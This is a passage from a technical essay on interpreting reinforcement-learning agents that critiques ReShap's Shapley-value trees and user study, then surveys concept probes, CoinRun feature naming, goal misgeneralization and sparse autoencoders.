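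The two papers show that little of what is learned about one network's features applies to another's. For the earlier paper's PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, feature 12 mattered most, and its values were in the thousands. Feature 13 was zero in all ten states Qian and Zhao list. In ReShap, the tree for a PPO agent in the same game begins with feature 13, and the cut-offs on the path above are all below 21. Someone who had worked out what feature 12 meant in the first network would have to start again with the second.

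Neither paper interprets any of the 16 numbers, so there was no interpretation to test. Both list this as a limitation and suggest using models that process images and text to find more meaningful features.

LunarLander shows what the same method can do with better features. Its state consists of eight physical quantities, including height, vertical speed v_y and rate of rotation ω. One path through the PPO agent's tree fires the main engine when v_y is below −0.1 and ω is below 0.02. A reader can easily understand this choice, because the craft is falling too fast. Vertical speed also had the largest average Shapley value for all three LunarLander agents. Qian and colleagues consider this intuitive, but speed and height are probably dependent during a landing, so part of the credit given to speed may reflect the information it carries about height.

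### Credits that don't fit the formula

Both papers give the formula for conditional filling-in, which replaces unknown features with values that fit the known ones, but neither describes how the program estimates the probabilities the formula requires. The Shapley values published in the earlier paper don't fit the formula, which suggests that the program didn't use it.

The papers give two versions of the formula, one for the number of the chosen action and one for an action's probability. Action numbers in Ms. Pac-Man run from 0 to 8, so a feature's credit can't exceed 8 in the first version, or 1 in the second. Yet Qian and Zhao's table for the DQN agent lists a credit of 362.5 for one feature.

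The credits for the PPO agent are smaller, but one of them is 2.51, which is too large for a probability. They don't fit the action number either. The efficiency axiom requires the credits in any state to add up to the action's number minus the average action number over all states, so two states with the same action must have the same total. The agent chooses action 6 in two of the listed states, but the credits add up to 1.88 in one and 2.76 in the other.

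In the PPO agent's first listed state, five features have nonzero values such as 5753.206. If no other state shares these values, conditional filling-in should give all five features the same credit, as with the patients whose values occur only once in the data. In the table, however, the five credits range from −0.46 to 2.51. Treating nearby values as equal could explain this discrepancy, but not the other two.

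A likely explanation is that the program used the standard SHAP software on some other output of the network, such as its estimates of the return. Most methods in that package use marginal filling-in. The published numbers don't prove this explanation, and ReShap shows its own Shapley values only as averages in charts, so they can't be checked the same way.

The difference matters because all 16 numbers come from the same four frames. A ghost moving closer may change several of them at once, so marginal filling-in may create combinations that no screen produces.

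### Fifty people and an older tree

ReShap's user study had 50 participants, compared with 30 in the forerunner's, all of whom had some training in reinforcement learning. Each participant received a decision tree and the feature values for four states of Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each state. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). ReShap charts the answers, response times and ratings but doesn't state an average for any of them.

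The four questions don't belong to the tree in the paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13, so participants couldn't have applied its first test. The values, all but one in the hundreds or thousands, do fit the forerunner's tree, which compares feature 12 with 14,173, feature 4 with 2,305 and feature 2 with 6,695. In the second question these features are 6,893, 765 and 6,188, all below their cut-offs, so the older tree gives action 7. The results therefore seem to concern the older tree, which was fitted to 36 states.

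Even with the right tree, the task would be a weak test of understanding, because a correct answer requires three comparisons between numbers, which someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could make. In Zytek's taxonomy, such an explanation would be simulatable but not understandable. The study also didn't compare the tree with any other explanation, so it doesn't support Qian and Zhao's conclusion that their approach substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. High trust wouldn't be reassuring either, because participants couldn't have noticed if the agent was using a false cue.

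### Searching a network for known concepts

One way to connect a network's numbers to something meaningful is to start from a concept that people already have. A probe is a small model that tries to predict the concept from the network's internal activity h, for example with

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where p̂ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The network itself stays as it is.

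*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied probes to AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. The concepts tested, such as material and king safety, came from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation rules were written by people. The probes predicted many of these concepts well from AlphaZero's activity, and showed at which layer and at what point in training each one appeared.

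However, a probe can succeed by reading a different concept from the one in its name. The side with more pieces usually has more moves available, so a probe for mobility may do fairly well by reading material. The car that follows another driver makes this easy to calculate. Suppose its network represents only whether the car ahead has stopped and contains no information about the traffic light. The record consists of these 1,000 states:

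| | Car ahead has stopped | Car ahead is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Light is red | 475 | 25 |
| Light is green | 25 | 475 |

A probe for "light is red" can detect only whether the car ahead has stopped and still be right in 950 states, or 95%. A researcher could then easily conclude that the network recognises red lights.

The remedy is to test the probe on states that separate the two concepts. In the 50 states where the light and the car ahead give different cues, this probe is always wrong. In a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. For mobility in chess, the test could use positions where both sides have equal material. If no recorded states separate the two concepts, somebody has to construct states that do, as with the road signs.

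A better-known control tests for a different problem, that a probe may simply memorise its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a language task a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe can learn random labels, its success on a real concept is weak evidence about the network. The probe for red lights would pass this control if it were too simple to learn random labels, but it would still be detecting the wrong concept.

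Even a probe that reads the right concept doesn't show that the policy uses it. The information may be present in the network without affecting the action. To test this, one can remove the part of the activity that the probe reads,

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and check whether the agent acts differently. In the car example, this would change the action if the car brakes for stopped cars, but the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the light. The test for use therefore has to come after the test that separates the concepts.

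### Naming features in CoinRun

Researchers can also start with features the network learned and try to name them. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined the units in one layer of a CoinRun agent into a smaller number of features and looked at which parts of the screen activated each one. Some features responded to recognisable things, such as saw-shaped obstacles and enemies moving left.

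They then tested some of these names by changing the network's weights so that the agent became blind to a feature. The blinded agent failed more often because of that obstacle or enemy. This is much stronger evidence for a name than a heatmap or a list of example screens, because the name led to a testable prediction about the agent's behaviour. Nobody has made a comparable prediction from any of ReShap's 16 numbers.

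Hilton and colleagues also found that features were easier to interpret in agents trained on more levels. They suggest that interpretable features arise only if training is diverse enough. One reason may be that an agent trained on few levels can rely on coincidences, such as a particular background appearing before a particular jump, which are less reliable across many levels.

Training on more levels doesn't remove a dependence between features that holds in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin elsewhere (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A feature that reliably responds to coins could therefore be correctly named and still predict the agent's behavior poorly.

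### Sparse autoencoders

Units that respond to a mixture of things are hard to name. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains these mixtures with the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same mixing in robot policies, where a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several units and each unit mixes parts of many quantities.

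A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns the activity x of a layer into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

$$f=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1.$$

W_enc, W_dec and b are learned weights, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss 𝓛 penalises reconstruction errors. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the sum of the entries of f, which favours descriptions with few nonzero entries.

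In a constructed example, two units have to represent three things. A nearby ghost produces the activity (1, 0), a nearby fruit (0, 1), and a dead end (0.71, 0.71). The statement "unit 1 is above 0.3" is true for both a ghost and a dead end. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction can distinguish the two. It could also represent the dead end as 0.71 of a ghost plus 0.71 of a fruit, but those entries add up to 1.42. The dead-end feature alone needs an entry of only 1, so the penalty is smaller for the correct description.

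This works only if the three things rarely occur together. If a ghost and a fruit are both near, the activity is (1, 1). The penalty for describing it correctly, as a ghost and a fruit, is 2, while the penalty for describing it as a dead end with a strength of 1.41 is only 1.41. For the same reason, if two things always occur together, the penalty is lower for one merged feature than for two separate ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on the car that always follows another driver could therefore produce a single feature for "red light and stopped car", even if the network represents the two separately.

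Researchers have begun to apply the method to policies. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features that correlate with success or failure in a robot policy's activity from 500 attempts at tasks. It uses an autoencoder with 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest at each moment. A feature that correlates with failure might represent the cause, such as a poor grip, or the result, such as an object on the floor. Since 64 features are four times as many as ReShap has, they help a reader only if most of them have reliable names.

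*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares features with concepts that people defined beforehand. The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it must work out where pieces belong. For each concept, such as the selected shape or the selected bucket, the researchers look for features that are rarely active without it and measure how many of the decisions involving the concept these features cover. This tests whether a feature's name fits, which ReShap does not do. But if a rule sends every star to the same bucket, a feature for the star and a feature for the bucket will be active in the same decisions and get the same scores. The selected bucket is also part of the agent's action, so a feature for it may show what the agent decided without showing why. Training encourages such features, because the autoencoder also has to predict the agent's action from its features.

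*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies knockoffs, a statistical control for correlated features, to sparse autoencoders. For each feature, a program generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as relevant only if it is clearly more useful than its copy. This can expose a feature that predicts the outcome only through its correlation with another feature. But if two features always agree, a copy that preserves their correlation has to be identical to the original, so neither feature can count as relevant.

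### Language models have no fixed list of features

Qian and colleagues suggest extending ReShap to language models trained by reinforcement learning, with the user's prompt as the state and each piece of a word as an action. Prompts vary in length, and the seventh word may be a name in one and a verb in the next, so there is no fixed list of features to credit. A sparse autoencoder offers a fixed list because it describes every position in the text with the same set of internal features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed autoencoder to track what a model learns in training, and *SAEPO* (2026) uses one during training to decide which parts of an answer should receive credit for the reward. *SAEPO* trains its autoencoder before the reinforcement learning starts and doesn't change it afterwards. This keeps the features comparable over time, but if the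 model begins to represent something new, the old features may describe it badly or not at all.
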